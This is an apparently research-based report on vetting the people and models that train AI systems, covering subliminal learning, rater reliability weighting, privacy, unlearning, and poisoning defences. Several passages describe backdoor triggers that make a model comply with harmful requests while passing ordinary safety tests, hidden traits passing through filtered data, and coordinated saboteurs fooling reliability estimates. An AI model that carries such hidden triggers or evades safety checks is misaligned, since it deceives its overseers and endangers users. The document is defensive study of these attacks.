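Checking a teacher's work can fail when the teacher is a model, because the work may transmit a trait that no reader can see in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the lists. The student acquired the preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves in *Subliminal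 Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In one of the stronger cases, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent.

The main explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal activity in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same internal structure can imitate those picks by learning the same shift, and so comes to love cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent cats differently, so the same numbers wouldn't produce the same preference in an unrelated student.

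This makes a shared base model the most important condition, though not a strictly necessary one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what small teacher and student models had in common and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. All the models in the table had the same design and pretraining text.

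| What else teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The condition matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. With that method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher passed on more of it than a teacher built on the student's own base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that finished text can also carry a trait between models if it covers a broad range of subjects.

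The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (a method called LoRA). With the wolf student, removing the standard opening instruction at test time cut the rate from 50 to 13 percent. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Most of this work concerns favourite animals, which are very different from values.

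Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a trait closer to values. They made two versions of one model, one more willing to risk harming people and one less willing. Both answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions both got right. They then trained students with different base models on the answers and gave them management decisions in which meeting a goal could hurt someone. The student of the cautious teacher avoided the harmful choice 59 percent of the time, and the student of the other teacher 31 percent. With another student model, the figures were 52 and 28 percent. Transfer from a second family of teachers was weaker, and with one student it almost disappeared.

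Filtering the text didn't solve the problem. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 percent of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how". Excluding those positions from training reduced the gap from 28 to 20 points in one student and from 23 to 10 in the other. When a third model rewrote the answers, a gap remained in every combination the researchers tried. More data can also make a hidden trait easier to detect in the student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that its measure of the trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000.

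A developer therefore has to vet both a teacher model and the text it produces. Testing the teacher's own behaviour isn't enough. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained with the statement at the end passed on much more of the bias. So the source record for a teacher should list its base model and its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes how a biased model can pass on a trait just by choosing among existing comparisons, so the record should also name any model that selected the data.

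When contractors paste in a chatbot's answers, the risk is probably greatest if the chatbot is the developer's own, since it may share a base model with the student. Human teachers don't share a base model with the student, so these experiments give no reason to expect a person's tastes to pass to the student through lists of numbers.

Good records can also help developers find a hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for developers who suspect something is wrong with a teacher but don't know what. The developer trains copies of one base model on several datasets from that teacher and compares how the weights change. The changes caused by each task vary, but the trait causes a small change that is almost identical in every copy. The method works only if the developer knows which datasets came from that teacher.

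### Protecting the raters

A record that reveals more about a teacher puts that person at greater risk. Ratings on abortion or euthanasia can expose someone's religion or politics, and a leak could lead to harassment or lost work. Replacing names with codes helps, but it does little to protect people in a small group. If the records include four recruitment routes, five age bands and two genders, there are 40 possible combinations, and many members of a first group of 50 would be the only person with their combination. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping personal details in a separate file that few people can open, since training and weighting require only the codes.

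The NSA and its partners suggest two further protections. Data masking replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. It is suitable for a copy that outsiders will study, but masking the teacher identifiers in the master record would make them useless. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. In its standard form, removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

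e^ε

where ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, the probability changes by no more than about 11 percent. The same limit applies to a saboteur, though ten saboteurs working together could change it by a factor of 2.7. The noise also makes the model less accurate. In a group of 50, each person supplies about 2 percent of the data, so hiding any one of them takes a lot of noise. The technique is better suited to later groups of thousands.

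Append-only records can also conflict with a rater's wish to withdraw. To address this, the developer could keep only codes and signatures in the permanent ledger and store names and ratings where it can delete them. The ledger would still show that a judgment had existed and which models had learned from it.

### What removing a teacher can undo

Deleting a teacher's data stops future models from learning from it but doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The most thorough remedy is to go back to the version saved before that teacher joined and repeat all later training without them. Staging reduces the amount of retraining only for teachers who joined late. Suppose a developer admits groups of 50, 500 and 5,000 people who each do the same amount of work. Removing someone in the third group means repeating 90 percent of the training, and removing someone in the first means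 repeating all of it. If the developer admits the 5,000 in ten equal batches, removing someone in the last batch means repeating 9 percent.

Even a full repeat leaves some indirect influence. The teacher may have persuaded the developer to change the guidelines, or influenced the model that wrote the answers other people compared. If the developer judged other teachers by how well they agreed with this one, those teachers' trust weights are now wrong too. The records for instructions and model versions show where to look for such effects. They can't help with copies of the model the developer has already released, or with models others have trained on its output.

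Correcting the finished model takes less work but is less reliable. Tang and Yen further trained students of the harm-accepting teacher with DPO on comparisons about safety. One student's rate of avoiding harm rose from 28 to 66 percent, above the 45 percent at which a student of the unaltered teacher had started. But that second student reached 73 percent after the same training, so 7 points of the original 17-point gap remained. With the other student model, the gap fell only from 15 points to 13. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers to the same prompts made all four students far worse, with none avoiding harm more than 8 percent of the time. A developer who checked only the corrected model's score could easily conclude that the teacher's influence was gone. To measure what remains, the developer needs a comparison model that never learned from that teacher.

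When a developer repeats the training, replacing the teacher's work is safer than only removing it. Tang and Yen found that replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's made students more cautious without a significant loss of accuracy. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini also suggest that replacement is safer. With human raters, the developer could begin by replacing the comparisons that only the removed rater had judged.

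## Estimating how far each teacher can be trusted

Once every judgment is linked to a teacher, the developer can calculate a trust weight, the number by which training multiplies that teacher's contributions. Comparisons of chatbot answers seldom have a known correct answer, so statisticians infer each person's reliability from how often they agree with everyone else. This works well when disagreements come from mistakes, but it can reduce a careful minority's influence to nothing when they come from differences of opinion.

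### Scoring people without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method alternates between guessing the answers and scoring the people who gave them. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips of people as bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, describes steps like these:

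1. Guess the right answer to each question from everyone's answers.
2. Work out how often each person's answers differ from the guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to people with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the scoring and guessing until the results settle.

The full version has a confusion matrix for each teacher, a table of how likely they are to give each answer depending on which answer is correct. It can therefore represent a habit, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard, as well as an overall error rate.

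A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose every question has two possible answers and teachers make their mistakes independently. If two teachers are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the rate a₁₂ at which they agree satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1) × (2q₂ − 1)

With three teachers, there are three such equations and three unknowns. If the first and second agree 74 percent of the time, the first and third 58 percent, and the second and third 56 percent, then the teachers could be right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time, respectively, or 10, 20 and 40 percent. To choose the first solution, the method has to assume that teachers are mostly right. If saboteurs supply most of the answers, it will score the honest teachers as unreliable.

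With only two teachers, the developer has one equation for two unknowns and so needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models, starting from 400 human-labelled items.

### How much a reliable teacher should count

If a teacher is right with probability q, their answer is q/(1 − q) times as likely to be right as wrong. Independent answers multiply these odds, so the logarithms add, and the best weight for each teacher is

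log(q / (1 − q))

A teacher who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.405. The better teacher outweighs five of the weaker ones (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). If all six disagree with the better teacher, there is a 56 percent chance that the six are right.

The weighted vote relies on the six making their mistakes independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. Suppose the six share one bias, perhaps because they all consult the same chatbot, and always give the same answer. Their six votes then contain no more information than one, and when they disagree with the better teacher, they are right 14 percent of the time. The weighted vote still follows them every time, so its accuracy falls to 60 percent, while following the better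 teacher alone would give 90 percent.

Estimating the weights from agreement makes this worse. Six people who always agree look almost perfect, because the method takes their shared answer as its guess at the correct one and scores everyone against it. The better teacher matches that answer only 58 percent of the time and gets a weight of 0.32. Saboteurs who coordinate their answers could exploit this, and an honest group that went through the same training could have the same effect.

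### A reliability parameter in the preference formula

A fixed error rate ignores the fact that people make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal in quality. A common alternative puts a reliability parameter for each teacher into the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues call it β, but that letter already has another meaning in DPO, so ρ is clearer. For teacher j,

P(j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρⱼ × (r(A) − r(B))))

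Suppose A's score is one point higher than B's. A teacher with ρ = 3 chooses A 95 percent of the time, and one with ρ = 1 does so 73 percent of the time. A teacher with ρ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative ρ tends to choose the worse answer. The contractor who told a journalist about picking answers at random or deliberately picking the worst would have a ρ between zero and a large negative number. If a teacher's ρ is consistently negative, the developer can still learn by reversing that teacher's choices.

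Multiplying every ρ by two and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data can reveal only relative reliability. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, compare teachers by having them all judge the same pair. If P is the probability that a teacher picks the worse item, the estimate is

log((1 − P) / P)

Someone who picks the better item 88 percent of the time scores 2 and someone who does so 73 percent of the time scores 1, so the first is rated twice as reliable. To assign these scores, the developer has to know which item is better. In simulations with two teachers whose true scores were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25, though Freedman and her co-authors call this accurate.

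A single reliability score for each teacher can also be too simple, because a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or depends on the rater's background. Using background risks giving people a low weight because of their age or education before they have judged anything.

### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build Dawid and Skene's idea into preference optimization. They assume that each comparison has a true preference, which teacher k reports correctly with probability ηₖ. The language model in training provides the guesses. If p is the probability it currently assigns to the recorded choice being the true one, the method maximizes the sum over all comparisons of

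log(p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

It does so in a loop. In the main experiments, every teacher starts with η = 0.9. For each comparison in a batch, the method calculates its confidence that the teacher reported the true preference:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

It then adjusts the language model to reduce −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)], which is the usual loss with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one. Finally, it moves each teacher's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of their comparisons in that batch.

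Suppose η is 0.9 and the model favors neither response, so p is 0.5. Then w is 0.9, and the comparison moves the model almost as much as it would in ordinary DPO. If the model gives the recorded choice only a 2 percent chance of being right, w drops to 0.16. Ordinary DPO pushes in proportion to 1 − p, so it would push the model hardest on such a comparison, at 0.98. RE-PO pushes in proportion to w − p, which is about 0.14 here. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training, but their formula implies that this happens only for teachers whose η is below 0.5. For other teachers, a choice that the model rates as improbable mostly has little effect.

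In the published examples, RE-PO was right to give the labels low confidence. One prompt asked for only a number from 1 to 14. The preferred answer in the dataset gave the right number and then invented and solved further problems, while the rejected answer gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO's confidence in that label was 0.037. The label was a clear mistake about following instructions, but the algorithm can't distinguish such a mistake from a disagreement about values.

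The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. With Mistral-7B, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent. The gain was smaller with three other starting values for η, which gave win rates between 30.9 and 31.4 percent. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in a few combinations of model and training method. The datasets for these tests did not record who made each judgment, so the researchers treated all the labels as one person's.

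Another test used MultiPref, a dataset that does identify its 227 human raters. RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral. It estimated that most raters had a reliability close to 1 and a smaller number were well below that. The low scores persisted whether the researchers set every rater's initial reliability to 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so they weren't simply a result of the starting value.

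Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned model could be confident in wrong labels. This matters for staged widening because the model that judges the second group's labels has just learned from the first group. Suppose the model is 95 percent sure of its answer to every question, and a new teacher agrees with half of its answers. If the developer holds the model fixed while the estimates settle, the new teacher's η falls from 0.90 to 0.66, then 0.53, then 0.51, and approaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5, w equals p and the teacher's judgments have no effect. In real training the model changes too, so a large enough second group might change its answers before this happens. RE-PO's experiments used all the teachers at once, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

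### Reliability-guided optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training the language model, so the model doesn't affect the scores. Their method, RGPO, needs several people to judge each pair of answers. It runs Dawid and Skene's procedure with three possible judgments (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie) and takes the most probable one as the label. A teacher's reliability is the average of their chances of being right in the three cases. The method drops every pair it labels a tie.

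For the remaining pairs, RGPO calculates how far the teachers agree, ignoring anyone who called a tie. If P is the reliability-weighted share who chose the first answer, the consistency is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 for an even split. Training multiplies the DPO loss for that pair by

½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Suppose λ is 1 and five equally reliable people judge a pair. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Because s is never negative, the weight never falls below 0.5, so contested pairs still have a good deal of influence if they survive the removal of ties.

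Many pairs are removed as ties. RGPO labels 29 percent of the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple averaging. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would have confused the model. Some probably are, but removing pairs because reliable people disagree about them also removes the cases where a second group could correct the first.

RGPO improved most results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, though two Arena-Hard results for a Qwen model got slightly worse. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, and the Arena-Hard rate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. The AlpacaEval 2 rate was 35.8 percent without the reliability estimates and 37.5 percent without the consistency weights, so most of the gain came from the estimates. Language models judged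 the quality of the answers in both this study and Cao and colleagues', so the gains are little evidence of whose values the trained models had kept.

Although both studies used the same 227 raters, their reliability scores differ widely. RGPO's average was 0.646, with most people between 0.5 and 0.8, while RE-PO's scores clustered near 1. The scales differ, since random guessing scores a third with three options and a half with two. The methods also treat people with little data differently. Huang and colleagues trace most scores below 0.4 to raters who had judged very few pairs. In RE-PO, the starting value still makes up 59 percent of a rater's η after five batches. RE-PO would therefore presume a newcomer is reliable, while RGPO would give them an almost arbitrary score. A developer shouldn't use such a score to dismiss anyone or set a pass mark without knowing how many judgments went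 into it.

### Choosing which teacher to ask

Developers can also use reliability scores to decide who judges the next comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that always asking the most reliable teacher can be wasteful. A perfectly reliable teacher chooses the better answer every time, whether it is better by a little or a lot. A teacher with ρ = 1 chooses it 52 percent of the time when the gap between the answers is 0.1 points and 88 percent when it is 2 points, so how often this teacher makes mistakes reveals how big the gap is.

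Their algorithm asks the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the scores. They tested it with 21 simulated teachers, whose ρ ranged from 0 to 4, and a learner trying to work out how much people care about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 questions, the learner learned faster than one that always asked the most reliable teacher. It tended to ask very reliable teachers early on, to find out which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to find out how much better.

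Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for each question and let the learner decide when to ask as well as whom. In one simulation, a system recommending conferences to a student could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random, and one nearly perfectly. A system that chose which professor to ask learned the value of each kind of paper much more accurately than a system given a random professor each time, and the latter typically failed to find the best conference. In another simulation, the "teachers" were three kinds of COVID-19 test with different prices and accuracies. The algorithm identified the best vaccine using fewer tests than methods with a fixed testing period.

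These results suggest that a developer shouldn't discard less reliable teachers after admitting a second group, since their judgments can add information that experts' judgments don't. But both studies used small artificial problems and assumed that all the teachers wanted the same thing. If someone scores low because they disagree, an algorithm that stops asking them will never collect the judgments that could correct their score. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased scores could lead a system to ask some groups too seldom, and suggest auditing the scores and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions.

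### How a careful minority can lose its influence

The main objection to all these methods is that they count disagreement as error. Imagine a minority whose members agree with the majority on 95 percent of uncontested questions and 5 percent of contested ones. They are as careful as anyone else. If the majority's answers become the guesses, the minority's estimated reliability depends on the mix of questions:

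| Share of questions that are contested | Minority's estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.23 | −1.21 |
| All | 0.05 | −2.94 |

When half the questions are contested, the method gives the minority the same weight as people who choose at random. When all of them are contested, the minority's weight is negative, so the method counts a minority vote for A as evidence for B, as it would a saboteur's. The minority's weight falls as the developer includes a larger share of contested questions, perhaps to learn about values.

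Researchers can exclude people with minority views without intending to. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that using agreement to measure quality encourages them to remove people who disagree. Asking the same questions again would distinguish these people from those who click at random, but not from saboteurs who answer consistently.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80 percent of them in a majority group and the rest in a minority. They varied how often the groups' true opinions differed and how often individuals answered at random. Dawid and Skene's method, majority voting and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but became less accurate about the minority's as the groups disagreed on more questions.

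### Measuring reliability where answers can be checked

One remedy, as with screening tests, is to score teachers only on questions with checkable answers. Members of the minority would then score 0.95, the same as everyone else. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) supports treating these questions differently from the rest. It recommends correcting disagreements that come from inattention or unclear instructions, and recording and studying those that come from people's beliefs and experiences.

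On contested questions, the developer can use reliability scores to decide whose votes to count, but shouldn't use them to calculate which side is right. Suppose ten teachers, each with a reliability of 0.95, split 8 to 2. Dawid and Skene's formula puts the odds that the majority is right at about 47 million to one, because it assumes that there is one right answer and that the two dissenters made independent mistakes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes gives the majority's answer a lead of only 1.4 points.

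A teacher's answers to checkable questions also reveal little about their tact or motives. A saboteur could answer all of these questions correctly and sabotage only the answers that can't be checked.

### Giving each group its own answers

Ivey and colleagues let each question have a separate right answer for each group. Their model assumes that a teacher either gives their group's answer or answers carelessly, and it estimates how often each teacher is careless. A member of the minority is therefore rated less reliable only for disagreeing with the rest of the minority. In simulations, the model's estimates of the teachers' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a related method that assumed a single right answer. The model also recovered most of the minority's opinions.

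Learning a small group's opinions takes much more data. With five judgments per question, 59 percent of the questions get no judgment from a group that makes up 10 percent of the raters. Five judgments per question were enough to recover the minority's opinions with 92 percent accuracy when it made up 30 percent of the raters, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10 percent. Assigning more of the questions directly to members of a small group would take fewer judgments than collecting more from everyone.

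In tests on real ratings, Ivey and colleagues divided raters by gender, age, race and education, and trained models to predict each group's ratings. Their method improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, probably because people within each group disagreed so much. Demographic groups may be poor stand-ins for groups with different values. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how often they agree with one another, which also avoids collecting personal details.

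Grouping teachers by agreement has a serious weakness when some of them are hostile. Saboteurs who coordinate their answers would form their own group, and the model would rate them as highly competent because they agree with one another. The model can separate careless teachers from careful ones, but it can't determine which groups deserve influence. Staged widening helps somewhat because the developer knows when each person joined and how they were recruited. If a new group's members all arrived in the same week through the same website, the developer would have reason to investigate before training on their answers.

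### Rewarding agreement across groups

Another approach looks for answers that people with different views both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula it uses to predict how user u will rate note n:

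rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generously this user rates. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and the system publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the system learns the viewpoints from the ratings alone, without labels for left or right, by finding whatever best accounts for why people vote differently. The fitting process penalizes large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where possible.

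Suppose 80 percent of users have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 percent have −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.35 for everyone. A note with iₙ = 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.45 gets 0.90 from the majority and 0 from the minority, for an average of 0.72. A note with iₙ = 0.40 and a viewpoint of 0 gets 0.75 from everyone. Their averages are almost the same, but only the second note qualifies for publication.

A developer could treat a chatbot's answers as the notes and use iₙ as their score. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the same mathematics to statements Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on, to find ones that both sides supported. In staged widening, answers that score well with both the first group and the newcomers would be the safest to train on, because neither group could get them accepted alone.

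This approach gives no answer when the groups disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the system's original name, found that most notes were highly polarized. The algorithm can leave a polarized note unpublished, but a chatbot has to respond when a user asks about abortion. A developer who trained only on answers with cross-group support might get a model that gives bland or evasive replies to such questions.

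It also needs a lot of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on iₙ has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose score would settle at 0.50 therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Nearly 530,000 notes had missed only this threshold in the main scoring algorithm, and a third of them would pass with more ratings of the same quality. X has about 1.5 million raters, but a first group of 50 would have to spend most of its time rating the same few answers.

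The formula represents a person's viewpoint as a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's developers chose this so that the model wouldn't fit chance patterns in the ratings. A minority that differs from everyone else on some other question, such as religion, may not register as a separate camp, and an answer can then pass without its support. Hostile raters could also block good answers if they were numerous enough to form a camp and rejected only the answers that everyone else liked. The algorithm does discount people who rate everything as unhelpful, because iᵤ absorbs their general negativity.

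## Using a small trusted group to check a large unvetted one

Scoring teachers by how often they agree with one another works only if most of them are honest. A developer with a vetted first group can also have that group judge a small number of items, called a trusted sample, and use the answers to decide which parts of a much larger dataset to believe. In theory this can work even when most of the larger dataset is bad.

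### How much damage a few people can do

A saboteur may need only a small, fixed number of examples to corrupt a model, however much honest data it also trains on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. This failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

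When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, the number of bad examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour only slowly. Anthropic cautions in its summary that producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

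Hostile ratings can do similar damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hostile user who could only send prompts and rate the answers, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on that user's ratings mixed with ordinary feedback. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were hostile, a model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5 percent before. With 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, a similar attack using false financial news succeeded 73 percent of the time.

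The effect was usually much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 percent of its answers were false. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 percent of solutions after 200 hostile ratings. Most of these figures come from a training method that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the false claims appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open ones. DPO looks considerably more resistant, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

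They suggest that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share, because most honest feedback is about something else and doesn't cancel them, like the neutral examples in Baines and colleagues' trading experiment. Capping new teachers' share of the data is therefore weak protection. If 5,000 newcomers make 100 judgments each, saboteurs who make just 0.1 percent of them still contribute 500. Trusted judgments on the same subject would counter those better than additional honest data on other subjects, but the developer may not know which subject the saboteurs have chosen.

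### Filtering out trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of filtering teachers by their conduct. They used about 200 labelled examples, roughly ten per user, to train a small classifier to recognize unsafe messages. Half of the simulated users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls, and ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

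To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They could then drop each label that conflicted with the prediction, drop everything from users whose labels conflicted too often, or do both. The table shows how often the resulting classifier was wrong on clean test messages.

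| What the filter removed | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, using perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter performed fairly close to one with perfect knowledge against ordinary trolls. Removing only whole users worked less well, because even trolls supplied some correct labels. Ju and colleagues also tried a related method on 527 messages people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. The method identified bad messages more accurately when it also considered the same user's other messages.

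None of the filters worked against gaslight trolls, who submitted only hard-to-recognize unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind to counter the trolls' labels. Vetted teachers could supply such messages. The filters also use the mixed data as their standard, so they depend on most labels being right. With ordinary trolls, 60 percent of labels were right.

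The team then applied user filtering to real feedback in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). They estimated that about 30 percent of BlenderBot 3's users had hostile or abusive conversations with it. A reward model trained on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings classified 80.7 percent of test messages correctly, and filtering out suspicious users raised this only to 82.0 percent. Training on about a quarter as many ratings, from crowdworkers who had completed a screening task, raised accuracy to 88.8 percent. Combining the crowdworkers' ratings with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2 percent.

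Vetting therefore seems to have helped much more than filtering, though crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, which favours the model trained on their ratings. Adding the public's ratings also lowered accuracy on a separate safety test from 90.4 to 87.6 percent. But people who behave badly in conversation can still give honest ratings. Crowdworkers approved of only 36 percent of the answers that hostile users had marked as off topic, about the same as for other users (39 percent). A developer who excluded everyone who had provoked the chatbot would lose useful feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes the gentler method of estimating how attentively each user compares answers.

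### Why majority voting fails when most data is bad

Suppose 1,000 people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Four hundred of the people answer honestly and correctly, while the other 600 are saboteurs who have agreed to always give the wrong answer. A majority vote gets every question wrong. Recruiting another 10,000 people in the same proportions only makes the wrong answers look more certain.

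No rule that uses only the answers can always tell which group is honest, because if the two groups are the same size, swapping their roles leaves the dataset unchanged. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use this symmetry to explain why a learner can't be sure of a single answer when the reliable fraction of the data, α, is one half or less. They propose list-decodable learning, in which the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

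The list can be short because bad data that resembles the good data shifts the result only a little, while very different data forms a separate cluster and leads to a separate candidate. If a fraction α of the data is reliable, at most 1/α clusters can be that large, so there are at most five when a fifth of the data is reliable. The best candidate gets less accurate as α falls. For estimating an average, its error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so it roughly doubles when the reliable fraction falls from 40 to 10 percent.

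A few trusted data points are then enough to choose from the list, an approach that Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. The number of trusted points needed to choose among m candidates grows only with log(m). The example above has two candidates, the honest group's answers and the saboteurs', which differ on every question. If a vetted teacher who is right 90 percent of the time judged five of the questions, the candidate that matched most of those judgments would be the honest one 99 percent of the time. If the candidates differed on only a tenth of the questions, the teacher would have to judge about 50 random questions to provide as much evidence.

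### How much work the manager and the workers must do

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) apply a similar idea to crowdsourcing. Some number of workers rate an equal number of items, such as a chatbot's answers, and a manager rates a few of the same items. In staged widening, the first group would be the manager and the newcomers would be the workers. The goal is to find the best items, and the amount of work depends on three numbers:

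- α is the fraction of workers who are reliable. Their ratings match the manager's on average, and they make their mistakes independently.
- β is the fraction of items to keep. If β is 0.5, the goal is to find the better half.
- ε is the acceptable loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the chosen items can be at most ε below that of the truly best ones.

The other workers can behave in any way at all, including colluding with full knowledge of what the reliable workers do. The theorem guarantees success with at least 99 percent probability if the manager rates about

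1 / (β × ε²)

items and each worker rates about

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

These formulas leave out constants, and the manager's also leaves out a logarithm. With β = 0.5, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the manager's figure is 1 / (0.5 × 0.01), or 200 items. Each worker's is 1 / (0.5 × 0.125 × 0.0001), or 160,000 items. The next table shows how both figures change with α and ε when β stays at 0.5.

| Reliable fraction α | Loss of quality ε | Items the manager rates | Items each worker rates |
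|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 27,000 |
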